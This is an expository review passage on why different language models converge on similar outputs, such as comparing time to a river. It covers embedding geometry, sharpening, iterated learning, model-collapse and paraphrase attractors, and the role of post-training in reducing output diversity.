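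This result strongly supports the language explanation, since it removes the random starting point as a source of disagreement. But the formula still depends on the training settings, which control, for example, how much weight common words receive, and the full solution holds only for some settings. Two developers who used the same text with different settings could get different embeddings, so a shared training recipe could still matter somewhat.

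### Circles, curves and the word "May"

In later work, Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months mathematically. The association between two months depends only on the interval between them, and falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. In a table with this symmetry, the strongest patterns are always waves. The slowest wave rises and falls once a year and takes two coordinates to describe. If the months are numbered m = 0 to 11, these coordinates are proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which place the months on a circle. Faster waves add ripples to the circle.

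The same mathematics predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around, and slow waves across the map for American states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and also inside Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. Their proofs cover only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is observed rather than proven.

They also explain why the circle remains without the month-to-month counts, which they removed by setting each of those entries in the table to the value for unrelated words. The rest of the vocabulary still indicates the time of year, because "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

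In the same way, many words could each add a little evidence that time resembles a river. But the seasons give the months an order that time and rivers don't have, and nobody has applied this theory to metaphors.

The irregularities in these shapes are at least as informative as the shapes themselves. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years. "May" sits out of place in the word embeddings because it is also an English verb. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar representations because the model is designed to process each digit separately. The circle of months may come from real seasonal patterns, such as ski resorts being busier in December. Two models could share any of these features, so finding the same geometry in both wouldn't show that language was the cause.

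### When almost every context is unique

Word2vec learns from pairs of words, but a language model predicts the next word from everything before it. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend the argument to language models, with concepts again emerging as the main patterns in the statistics of the training data. Training gives two contexts similar internal representations when the same words can follow both. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" and a similar sentence about another coastal city might both continue with "beaches".

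But a passage of a few hundred words is usually unique, so it has exactly one next word in the training text and no overlapping continuations to link it to other passages. A theory called neural collapse predicts that a model trained on such data for long enough will place contexts with different next words equally far apart. "Red circle" would then be as far from "red square" as from "blue star".

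Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with three artificial languages whose correct semantic structure they knew. In the simplest, each of 800 examples contained a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The model had to identify the combination of color and shape, such as "red circle". The eight possible answers were unrelated symbols, so they gave no indication that two red shapes were similar.

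After 30 passes through the data, the models nonetheless represented two examples more similarly the more attributes the examples shared. In some models the correlation with the ideal semantic pattern was close to 1. By 10,000 passes much of this structure had faded, and the representations had moved toward the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. The largest models showed both effects most strongly.

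The second language had simple sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb together determined the class of the object. In the third, the structure of a bracketed tree determined which earlier word mattered. Semantic structure rose and then declined in both, though in the third language it peaked later and narrow models kept more of it.

Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model that ignores word order. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's first training step favours the semantic arrangement. When they stopped scaling every representation to the same length, the model kept the semantic structure to the end of training. So whether the structure lasts can depend on the model's design as well as on the data.

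Developers don't usually train commercial models on the same text thousands of times, so training may stop while the structure is still strong. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when the training data is always new. They also note that the first few words of a document recur with different continuations, which could help real models build semantic structure in the ordinary way.

This result supports the language explanation by showing that models can find semantic structure even when no context repeats. It also shows that the same data can produce different internal geometry at different points in training. A fully collapsed model could still label every training example correctly.

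### Why the same probabilities don't give the same few answers

The cross-entropy argument explains why two models might learn the same probabilities, but not why those probabilities would be concentrated on a few answers. If 3% of the answers in a source use a candle, two models that learned the source perfectly would both use one in only 0.09% of pairs. Two perfect learners of Source A would give the same named vehicle in about 28% of pairs. In the newer set of time metaphors from Schaeffer and colleagues, two answers from different models both use a river about 64% of the time.

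Models that faithfully reproduced human language would use a river in 80.5% of their answers only if people did so about as often when asked the same thing. People may do so, but nobody can check without reliable human answers. If people's answers are more varied, something other than faithful learning must raise the probability of answers that were already likely, because exaggerating those probabilities worsens a model's pretraining score.

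The score also constrains a model only on contexts that occur in its source. Web pages don't typically contain a request for a metaphor followed directly by a one-sentence reply, so two models could predict ordinary text equally well and still respond differently to such a request. The base models that Fortier and colleagues prompted did favour different metaphors for time, whereas models that had learned the same source perfectly would have favoured the same one.

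The geometry of word embeddings also doesn't explain by itself why a model would choose "river" as a metaphor for time. "Hour" probably lies closer to "time" than "river" does, but "time is an hour" isn't a metaphor. A good metaphor compares its subject to something that resembles it in some ways and differs from it in others, and the theories of word embeddings don't predict which of the many candidates a model will choose.

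Finally, the argument doesn't show whether models agree because of language itself or because they trained on the same documents. Two models trained on the same 10,000 metaphors would agree about the candle, but so would two trained on separate samples from the same source. The difference would show mainly in rare material. If a metaphor makes up one in 10,000, two developers with identical collections would both have it or both lack it, while two with separate collections of 10,000 would differ almost half the time. Comparisons to a river are far too common to distinguish the two cases. Even rare metaphors would be a noisy test, because the training runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared disagreed most about rare words despite using the same text.

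## How does a slight common preference become an attractor?

Sharpening and iteration can both exaggerate a preference that models have learned from text. Sharpening makes likely outputs even likelier within a single answer, while iteration applies a small bias repeatedly over many steps. Only iteration can produce an attractor in the strict sense, but sharpening can make the attractor much stronger.

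### Sharpening a small lead

Suppose model A compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, to a thief in 30%, and to each of six other things in 5%. Model B uses the river in 35% and the thief in 33%, and splits the other 32% equally among the same six alternatives. If we draw one answer from each model, the two match with probability

0.40 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.33 + 6 × 0.05 × 0.053 ≈ 0.255,

or about 25%.

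A temperature of 1/3 raises every probability to the third power and rescales the results. The river's probability rises to 70% in model A and 54% in model B, the six alternatives almost disappear, and the two models match about 51% of the time. This happens without either model learning more about time or having any contact with the other.

A third model, C, is the same as B except that the top two are swapped, so it uses the thief in 35% of its answers and the river in 33%. Before any sharpening, C matches A almost exactly as often as B does.

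| Power applied to each probability | A and B match | A and C match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 47.3% |
| 10 | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

With unlimited sharpening, every model always gives its top answer, so two models always agree if they share a top answer and never agree otherwise. B and C differ by only two percentage points on each of two answers, but because their top answers differ, they end up never agreeing.

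The match between A and C rises before it falls, because mild sharpening moves probability from the six alternatives to two answers that are likely under both models. So mild sharpening can make models look more alike even if their most likely answers differ.

Sharpening always makes a model repeat itself more, whether it raises or lowers the model's agreement with other models. This might help explain why Qiu and colleagues found that newer models repeat themselves more but resemble each other less on most measures, although they did not test this explanation.

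Sharpening makes the language explanation easier to defend, because language only has to make the river each model's most likely answer, not a majority answer. In the invented poetry archive from the previous section, 45% of the metaphors for time used a river. If four other vehicles share the archive's "anything else" category equally, raising each share to the third power and rescaling brings the river to 84%, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured in real models.

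But sharpening can't create a common favourite. In the invented business collection, money comes first at 40%, and the same sharpening raises it to 77%. A model trained on the archive and one trained on the business collection would match 18% of the time before sharpening and only 7% afterwards.

Low temperatures and sampling cutoffs sharpen a model's output, and post-training can too. A low temperature did not produce the river majority, so post-training is a more likely source of it.

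### Repeating a small drift

In a long conversation or a chain of rewrites, each output becomes part of the next input. The simplest mathematical model of this loop is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here we need two states, one where the exchange is on a certain theme and one where it is not.

Suppose that an ordinary exchange drifts into the theme with probability a = 2% per turn, and that an exchange on the theme leaves it with probability b = 0.2%. In the long run, movement in must balance movement out. If π is the theme's long-run share, then (1 − π) × a = π × b, so

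π = a / (a + b) = 0.02 / 0.022 ≈ 91%.

This takes a while to happen. For exchanges that start off the theme, the share on it after 30 turns is

π × [1 − (1 − a − b)^30] = 0.91 × (1 − 0.978^30) ≈ 44%.

The low leaving rate matters most here because it makes an average visit to the theme last 1/0.002 = 500 turns. If the leaving rate were 2%, an average visit would last 50 turns and the long-run share would fall to 50%.

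Ordinary testing would barely distinguish a model with the first leaving rate from a model with the second. From a neutral start, both enter the theme equally often, and after 30 turns 44% of the first model's conversations and 35% of the second's are on it. In the long run, though, the theme takes up most of the first model's time and half of the second's. It would take up only 9% of the time of a third model that enters at 0.2% per turn and leaves at 2%. None of these rates differ by more than 1.8 percentage points per turn, so even if language gives separate models nearly the same preferences, they can still have different attractors.

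A short experiment can also miss an attractor. With the original rates, 96% of exchanges that start on the theme are on it after 30 turns, compared with 44% of those that start elsewhere. This difference eventually disappears as the exchanges continue.

Real conversations don't quite fit this description, because a model usually rereads the whole exchange before each reply. The longer a theme has lasted, the more text there is to keep the model on it, so the leaving rate may fall over time.

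### What chains of learners converge to

Iteration can also happen across generations, when each learner learns from the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows the rules of probability.

Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each possible language h before hearing any examples. After hearing examples d, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior:

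P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d)

Each learner samples a language from the posterior, then uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner has a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that the languages in one generation already follow the prior. Then the examples follow P(d), and the probability that the next learner picks h is

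Σ P(h|d) × P(d) = Σ P(d|h) × P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible sets of examples. The last step works because the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1. So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there.

The result requires all learners to have the same prior, learn in the same way, and be right about how a speaker of each language produces examples. They must also sample a language from the posterior instead of always choosing the most probable one. The chain of learners must be ergodic, meaning it can get from any language to any other and doesn't rotate through them in a fixed order.

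In Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), *Iterated Learning*, people in chains each learned a mathematical function from the previous person's responses. The chains converged as the theory predicts. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, they settled on straight, rising lines within one to four generations, regardless of the starting data.

Under the theorem, if the prior gives a language 60%, the chain settles at 60% whatever the original examples were. Iteration therefore doesn't strengthen a slight preference.

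The result changes if each learner chooses the most probable language, which amounts to unlimited sharpening at every step. Griffiths and Kalish analyse a case with two languages that use the same word for half of all objects. Speakers make errors 5% of the time, each learner hears one example, and learners slightly prefer the first language.

If the speaker has the second language, the learner switches to the first whenever the example fits both languages (50%) or contains a misleading error (another 2.5%). If the speaker has the first language, the learner switches only after a misleading error (2.5%). In the long run, the first language's share is 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025), or about 95%.

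The result is the same whether the prior for the first language is 60% or 51%. At 49%, its long-run share drops to about 5%. A slight common preference can therefore become a strong common attractor, but only if every learner prefers the same language.

*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly concludes that weak learning biases may be enough to produce features that nearly every human language has. If the same is true of models, a weak shared bias could be enough to make them agree strongly.

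The theorem also doesn't cover chains that mix different kinds of learner, as happens on the web when later models learn from text written by several companies' models. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes work by Navarro and colleagues in which the stronger biases prevail in mixed chains. One model with a strong preference could then influence the outcome more than several models with weak ones.

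The theorem also does not identify the source of a prior. Griffiths and Kalish use the word for anything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, including memory limits, general learning methods and data from other areas. A language model's prior in this sense could come from the statistics of English, particular documents or the training recipe, and convergence to a common prior is compatible with all three.

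### Models that learn from their own output

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* comes closest to testing the theorem with language models. The experiment began with 50,000 passages of text. In each of ten generations, the previous model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. They started from the base model each time so that every learner would have the same prior, as the theorem requires.

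The two base models were Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. Each ran with five random seeds, and the divergence between seeds fell from 0.042 to 0.019.

The chains lost rare material first. By the third generation, some rare irregular verbs had become regular, such as "wringed" for "wrung", while the common "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, and the most common quarter kept 88%.

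A separate set of LLaMA-2 chains started from artificial text with a completely regular grammar. On a measure of how systematically sentence form follows meaning, the ordinary chains fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and the artificial ones from 0.52 to 0.33. This convergence is better evidence of an attractor than the agreement between seeds, because the starting texts were very different.

Sharpening made the effect stronger. At a temperature of 1, the share of verb forms that were regular rose from 62% to 81% over the ten generations. At 0.5, it reached 92%.

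The seeds approached an attractor of a single model, since every LLaMA-2 run returned to the same weights. Mistral's results are more relevant to whether separate models share an attractor, and they are close to LLaMA-2's. At the usual temperature of 0.8, LLaMA-2's share of regular forms ended between 85% and 89% across seeds, and Mistral's averaged 84%. On the measure of systematic form, LLaMA-2 ended between 0.29 and 0.33, and Mistral at 0.34.

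Mistral is thus just outside LLaMA-2's range on both measures. It also changed more slowly, and neither model had finished converging, since LLaMA-2 takes an estimated 17 generations to complete 95% of its convergence. The two models could have slightly different attractors or be approaching the same one at different speeds.

Even if two models reached the same endpoint, they would be alike in broad features of grammar and vocabulary, and both could write "wringed" while favouring different metaphors. The attractor also depends on the procedure. When the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and consistency, LLaMA-2's measure of systematic form ended at 0.48 instead of 0.31.

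### Models that rewrite text

A loop can have attractors even if the model's weights never change. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase human-written texts, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input for the next round.

The wording soon began to alternate. In one chain from GPT-4o-mini, the description of the US Senate filibuster switched between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection". To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, using a score that is 1 when the two are identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 on English sentences and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86.

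The task probably explains why the cycles have two steps. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the model can't repeat its preferred wording twice in a row, but it can return to it a round later. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

Selecting the most probable candidate sharpens the output at every round and contributes to the cycles. When the researchers chose a candidate at random instead, the alternation weakened. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round barely affected the alternation (the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73).

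Wang and colleagues argue that several models share these attractors. They alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B within one chain, and the two-step cycle remained. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B as the rounds went on. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of a "more general statistical optimum" that many models move toward.

This is evidence of a shared preference, since four models with unrelated preferences would presumably keep changing the text in different ways. However, the score compares a chain only with its own earlier rounds, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o and Qwen, working separately from the same sentence, would arrive at the same two wordings. A mixed chain could also settle on a compromise that none of its models would reach alone.

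These attractors are also narrow. Each paraphrase has to keep the original meaning, so a sentence about the filibuster stays about the filibuster. Every starting sentence has its own small cycle, whereas a shared theme would have to draw in texts about many different subjects.

A text can change subject more easily when the task is more open-ended. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through 50 copies of the same model, one after another. Depending on the chain, the copies were told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tested six models on 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, text and task.

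Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the initial text:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the rule leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), which they treat as the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. In an invented example with I = 400 characters and s = 0.2, a text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600, then 520, then 504, approaching an attractor at 500.

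All six models moved toward texts with almost no toxicity, defined here as rude or disrespectful language. This shared attractor is unsurprising because most ordinary text already scores close to zero for toxicity. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. On positivity, the chains from the two Llama 3 models split into two groups, so a single fixed point describes them poorly.

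Whether models share an attractor therefore depends on what we measure. None of the four measures (the fourth was reading difficulty) covers a text's subject, so the chains could all have become polite while discussing different subjects.

Attraction was strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. This is relevant to requests for metaphors because they also give a model a lot of freedom. The first step did not reliably predict later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

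### Convergence across a model's layers

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) examines repeated steps that occur inside a model, before it writes anything. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. Chytas and Singh found that prompts about the same subject produce similar numbers at certain layers, even when the prompts share few words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the questions "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" produce nearly the same numbers at layer 24.

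They propose that the layers act like a contraction, a transformation that brings any two points closer together. If a contraction halves every distance, points that start 16 units apart are one unit apart after four steps. Repeating the same contraction indefinitely brings every starting point to a single fixed point.

Chytas and Singh estimated where a subject's attractor lies by averaging the internal representations of prompts about that subject. They then listed the words this average made most likely. For Harry Potter, the list included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and the pound sign, which was not in the prompts.

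The clusters are clear, but calling them attractors is partly a conjecture. Each layer has its own weights, so the model applies a different transformation at each step, and it stops after a fixed number of layers. Chytas and Singh approximate the layers with a single repeated contraction, which doesn't establish whether the representations would keep converging if the process continued.

These attractors belong to one model. Chytas and Singh also found clusters in Qwen and Gemma models, but each model has its own internal space, so a point in Qwen's can't be compared directly with a point in Llama's. Similar clustering shows that the models group prompts in a similar way, but not that they have the same attractors or would give the same answers.

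This convergence might explain Jiang and colleagues' finding that rewording a request changes the answers very little. Different wordings could lead to nearly the same internal state, and so to similar probabilities for the next word. But even if this happened reliably in two models, one could always choose the river and the other the thief.

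## At which stage of training does the agreement appear?

If base models already favour the same answers, at least part of the agreement must come from pretraining, though the cause could be either the statistics of language or shared text. If the agreement first appears in post-training, language itself is a less likely cause, because shared training methods or copying between models would explain the agreement more simply.

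Researchers need a model's intermediate versions to compare training stages, but most companies don't release them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from two open families made by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 3 is a set of models trained from scratch, and Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1.

### From base model to assistant

Fortier and colleagues gave 100 Infinity-Chat prompts to four of these models after each stage of post-training. They collected 50 answers per prompt and calculated the average cosine similarity between answers from the same model.

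| Model | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Similarity was already high after fine-tuning, the first stage, before the models had learned from preference data. The later stages barely changed which prompts produced the most repetitive answers (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between the rankings after fine-tuning and at the end).

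Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas still score 0.70 to 0.72, and the first column is less impressive against that baseline. Tülu 3 8B scores 0.706 after fine-tuning, so its answers may hardly have converged by then, and most of its excess similarity seems to come from preference training. OLMo is clearly above the baseline from the start.

This comparison leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to produce usable answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included one in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They followed OLMo 3 7B from its base model through two versions: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. On 15 tasks, from summaries to short stories, they measured the average embedding distance between 16 outputs per prompt.

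Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Instruct lost 38% in fine-tuning, 23% in preference training and 5% in reinforcement learning. Think kept 38% of the original diversity and Instruct kept a similar 34%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

Some of the lost variety was variety in mistakes, which base models make more often. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

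They suggest that the training data determines at which stage the loss occurs. Think's fine-tuning answers came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. This might explain why researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's diversity toward its target, depending on the model and the data.

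All of these figures describe how much one model repeats itself. Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between different models in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines. It fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so the models' answers ended up about a third closer in meaning. (Their headings, openings and closings grew further apart.)

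Preference training therefore increased agreement between models that started from different base models. A shared recipe is an obvious possible explanation, since one organisation designed both pipelines. Sharpening, which makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely, could also have increased agreement if those outputs were already the same across the models.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

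To find out whether fine-tuning creates favourite metaphors or only exposes existing ones, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They used 950 general examples from LIMA, a small public dataset with no requests for metaphors, and added 30 requests for metaphors with answers. None of these 30 examples mentioned the topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles they were watching for.

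They then asked for 100 metaphors on each topic. One image was clearly the most common for every topic except hope, where answers varied more. For time, it was the river. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of answers. More permissive sampling settings lowered this to 28% or 30% but did not change which image was most common for each topic.

The 30 examples taught the model what an answer should look like but not which vehicle to use, so the river presumably came from pretraining. This is slightly uncertain because Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, so the training set contained some of another model's style, though none of the vehicles under test.

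In the next experiment, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic and varied how popular its vehicle already was.

| Vehicle in the added example | Share of answers that used it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48% to 92%, depending on the topic |
| Its sixth choice | 1% to 12% |
| An implausible food | 0% |

The food metaphors included "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After training on it, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and never compared it to a sandwich.

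A single example can have little effect even when the metaphor is ordinary. The thief was the sixth choice for time, and one example did little to raise its share. An extra example doesn't always help the favourite either. When the researchers adjusted all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on, one more river example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, but one more photograph example slightly lowered the photograph's share of answers about nostalgia, from 79% to 75%.

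Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up limits this conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich example when they repeated it five to seven times. Those copies made up less than 1% of the training examples.

They reply that even one copy is a generous amount, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their fine-tuning data. That is a fair point about the river metaphor. But commercial post-training uses far more data than this experiment did, and even OLMo's fine-tuning sets contain over two million examples, so a phrase could easily appear in them more than seven times. We don't know whether seven copies would still be enough in a set of that size, or whether the phrase would need the same share of the data, which would be more than 10,000 copies. The repetition test also covered only metaphors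 for time.

### What base models say when asked

Fortier and colleagues also prompted base models directly. When they gave a model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", its continuations varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, the continuations became much more uniform. The earlier figures covered time under this assistant-style prompt, and the table adds four other topics.

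| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The shared favourites for doubt and language are evidence of agreement before post-training, because with so many possible vehicles, three unrelated preferences would be unlikely to match for both. The favourites for hope differ, but all three give off light.

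However, two models can have the same most common metaphor without their answers matching often. Llama and OLMo both compare doubt to a shadow in only about 15% of pairs of answers (0.51 × 0.30), and OLMo and Qwen both compare language to a bridge in about 24%. Agreement is high only for time, which OLMo and Qwen both compare to a thief in about 65% of pairs. Commercial assistants agree at roughly the same rate, but their most common metaphor for time is a river, as is Llama's. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for convergence within each base model than across base models.

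The prompt also matters a great deal. In another test, the researchers showed a base model three example metaphors before asking for one about time.

| Kind of examples | River | Thief | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| One common, one less usual, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Less usual | 27% | 2% | 71% |

None of the vehicles in the examples became a favourite, so the model wasn't simply copying them. It seems to have matched how conventional the examples were, giving a cliché after clichés and something fresher after fresher images. The cheerful greeting may work the same way, by signalling that a conventional answer comes next.

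This suggests that post-training plays a modest role. A base model has learned both conventional and unusual answers, and which it gives depends on the preceding text. Post-training could produce the river majority just by making the model treat every request as a request for the conventional answer, though the model would still have to learn the convention in pretraining.

How pretraining produces the agreement is unclear. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text alone doesn't predict which answers models converge on. This counts equally against the simplest versions of the language and shared-text explanations, in which models converge on the most common metaphor. Less direct patterns, such as verbs used for both time and rivers, could still be responsible, but nobody has shown that those predict the answers either. The researchers leave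 a direct study of pretraining text to future work.

The pretraining data of recent base models may also include a good deal of chatbot text. Qwen3 gave uniform answers with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-style examples. An opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." would be especially likely to bring out whatever a model had learned from chatbot text.

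### The number seven

Random numbers provide a cleaner test of amplification because the ideal distribution is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The assistants built on them preferred 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own assistant chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers.

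People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, so the base model could have picked up its slight preference from human writing. Post-training then exaggerated it. The language explanation depends on this pattern, but these assistants all share a base model, so their agreement isn't evidence that independent models agree.

Tülu was closest to the base model when it had received only fine-tuning. This fits Tülu's similarity scores, whose largest measured rise came with preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports more extreme results. When the models should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option, which the paper attributes to post-training.

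But post-training does more than lower the temperature. When West and Potts raised the assistants' temperature until their next-word probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, the numbers they generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness went into outputs that weren't valid numbers.

The assistants were also easy to beat at hide-and-seek because they had become more predictable. Against an opponent that knew each model's probabilities, the 70B base model avoided being found in 75.5% of rounds, compared with 31.0% for Meta's assistant.

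In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base model's best poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training models on preferences like these would do little to preserve originality.

But the two assistants in the contest became repetitive in different ways. One began all five of its sample poems about sleep with "Softly", while the other began four of its five with "In". They had the same base model, so the difference must have come from their post-training.

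### Why raters might favour the usual answer

Preference training could amplify common answers because raters like familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would still contain this "typicality bias".

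A short formula shows what the bias does. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y before preference training, and let u(y) be the answer's quality apart from its familiarity. With typicality bias of strength α, the reward is

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Preference training typically aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The penalty stops the model from changing too much. The distribution that achieves the best balance is

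q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves only sharpening, which raises every probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3, as in the earlier example of the invented poetry archive.

Sharpening alone can't make models agree if their favourites differ. But raters may judge familiarity by what they have read themselves, whichever model they are rating. If c(y) is how common an answer is in the raters' experience, the formula becomes

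q(y) ∝ p(y) × c(y)^(α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

Model C from the previous section uses the thief 35% of the time and the river 33%. If its raters know the poetry archive, where the river accounts for 45% and the thief 25%, and if α equals β and the answers are equally good, the river's weight is 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.149 and the thief's is 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.088, so the river overtakes the thief.

Raters with similar tastes could therefore make models agree when they would otherwise have disagreed. That agreement would count as the effect of a shared training recipe, but the raters' tastes would come partly from the language they have read, so the effects of the recipe and of language are hard to separate here.

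Human raters can't be the only cause, though. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared fine-tuned models with versions that also went through preference training. In every pair where both models gave enough usable answers, the preferences came from AI feedback, not from people. Either the AI judges had a similar bias or something else about preference training narrows the answers.

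In one of their tests, simulated people chose the colour that goes best with each of 199 words. The score measured how much they differed from one another, beyond the variation in each one's own answers. Real people scored 15.82. Every model scored well below that, and preference training lowered the score by about another 0.5 on average. Most of the human diversity was evidently missing before preference training began. It is unclear whether the models had lost it or never acquired it, because the only true base model in the study gave too many invalid answers.

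Some of the models' colour choices were easy to interpret, such as green for jealousy and gold for fame. Murthy and colleagues suggest that such answers come from words that often occur together, as in "green with jealousy". People's answers for abstract words varied more, perhaps because people have associations that they rarely write down.

### Preferences that the base model lacks

Post-training may also give models a shared outlook that their base models don't have. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight assistants from six companies a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (animate and purposeful). On average, the assistants scored below the human mean on all four scales and differed from one another less than people do.

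The researchers gave the same questionnaire to the Llama 3.1 70B base model and to the assistant Meta made from it. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The assistant scored about the same as the base model for enticing, but its other three scores were significantly lower and close to those of the group of eight.

Post-training appears to have created this agreement. It would be hard to attribute to language itself, because a model that had learned the statistics of English didn't show the shared bleakness until Meta trained it further.

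But the comparison covers only one pair of models. A base model that answered almost at random would score near the middle of each scale, which might fall within the human range without reflecting any outlook. Sharpening could also lower an average without adding any new belief. If the base model's most likely answer to a question was gloomy but its less likely answers were cheerful, removing the less likely ones would make the model look bleaker. The full spread of the base model's answers to each question would help to show whether either of these effects explains the result.

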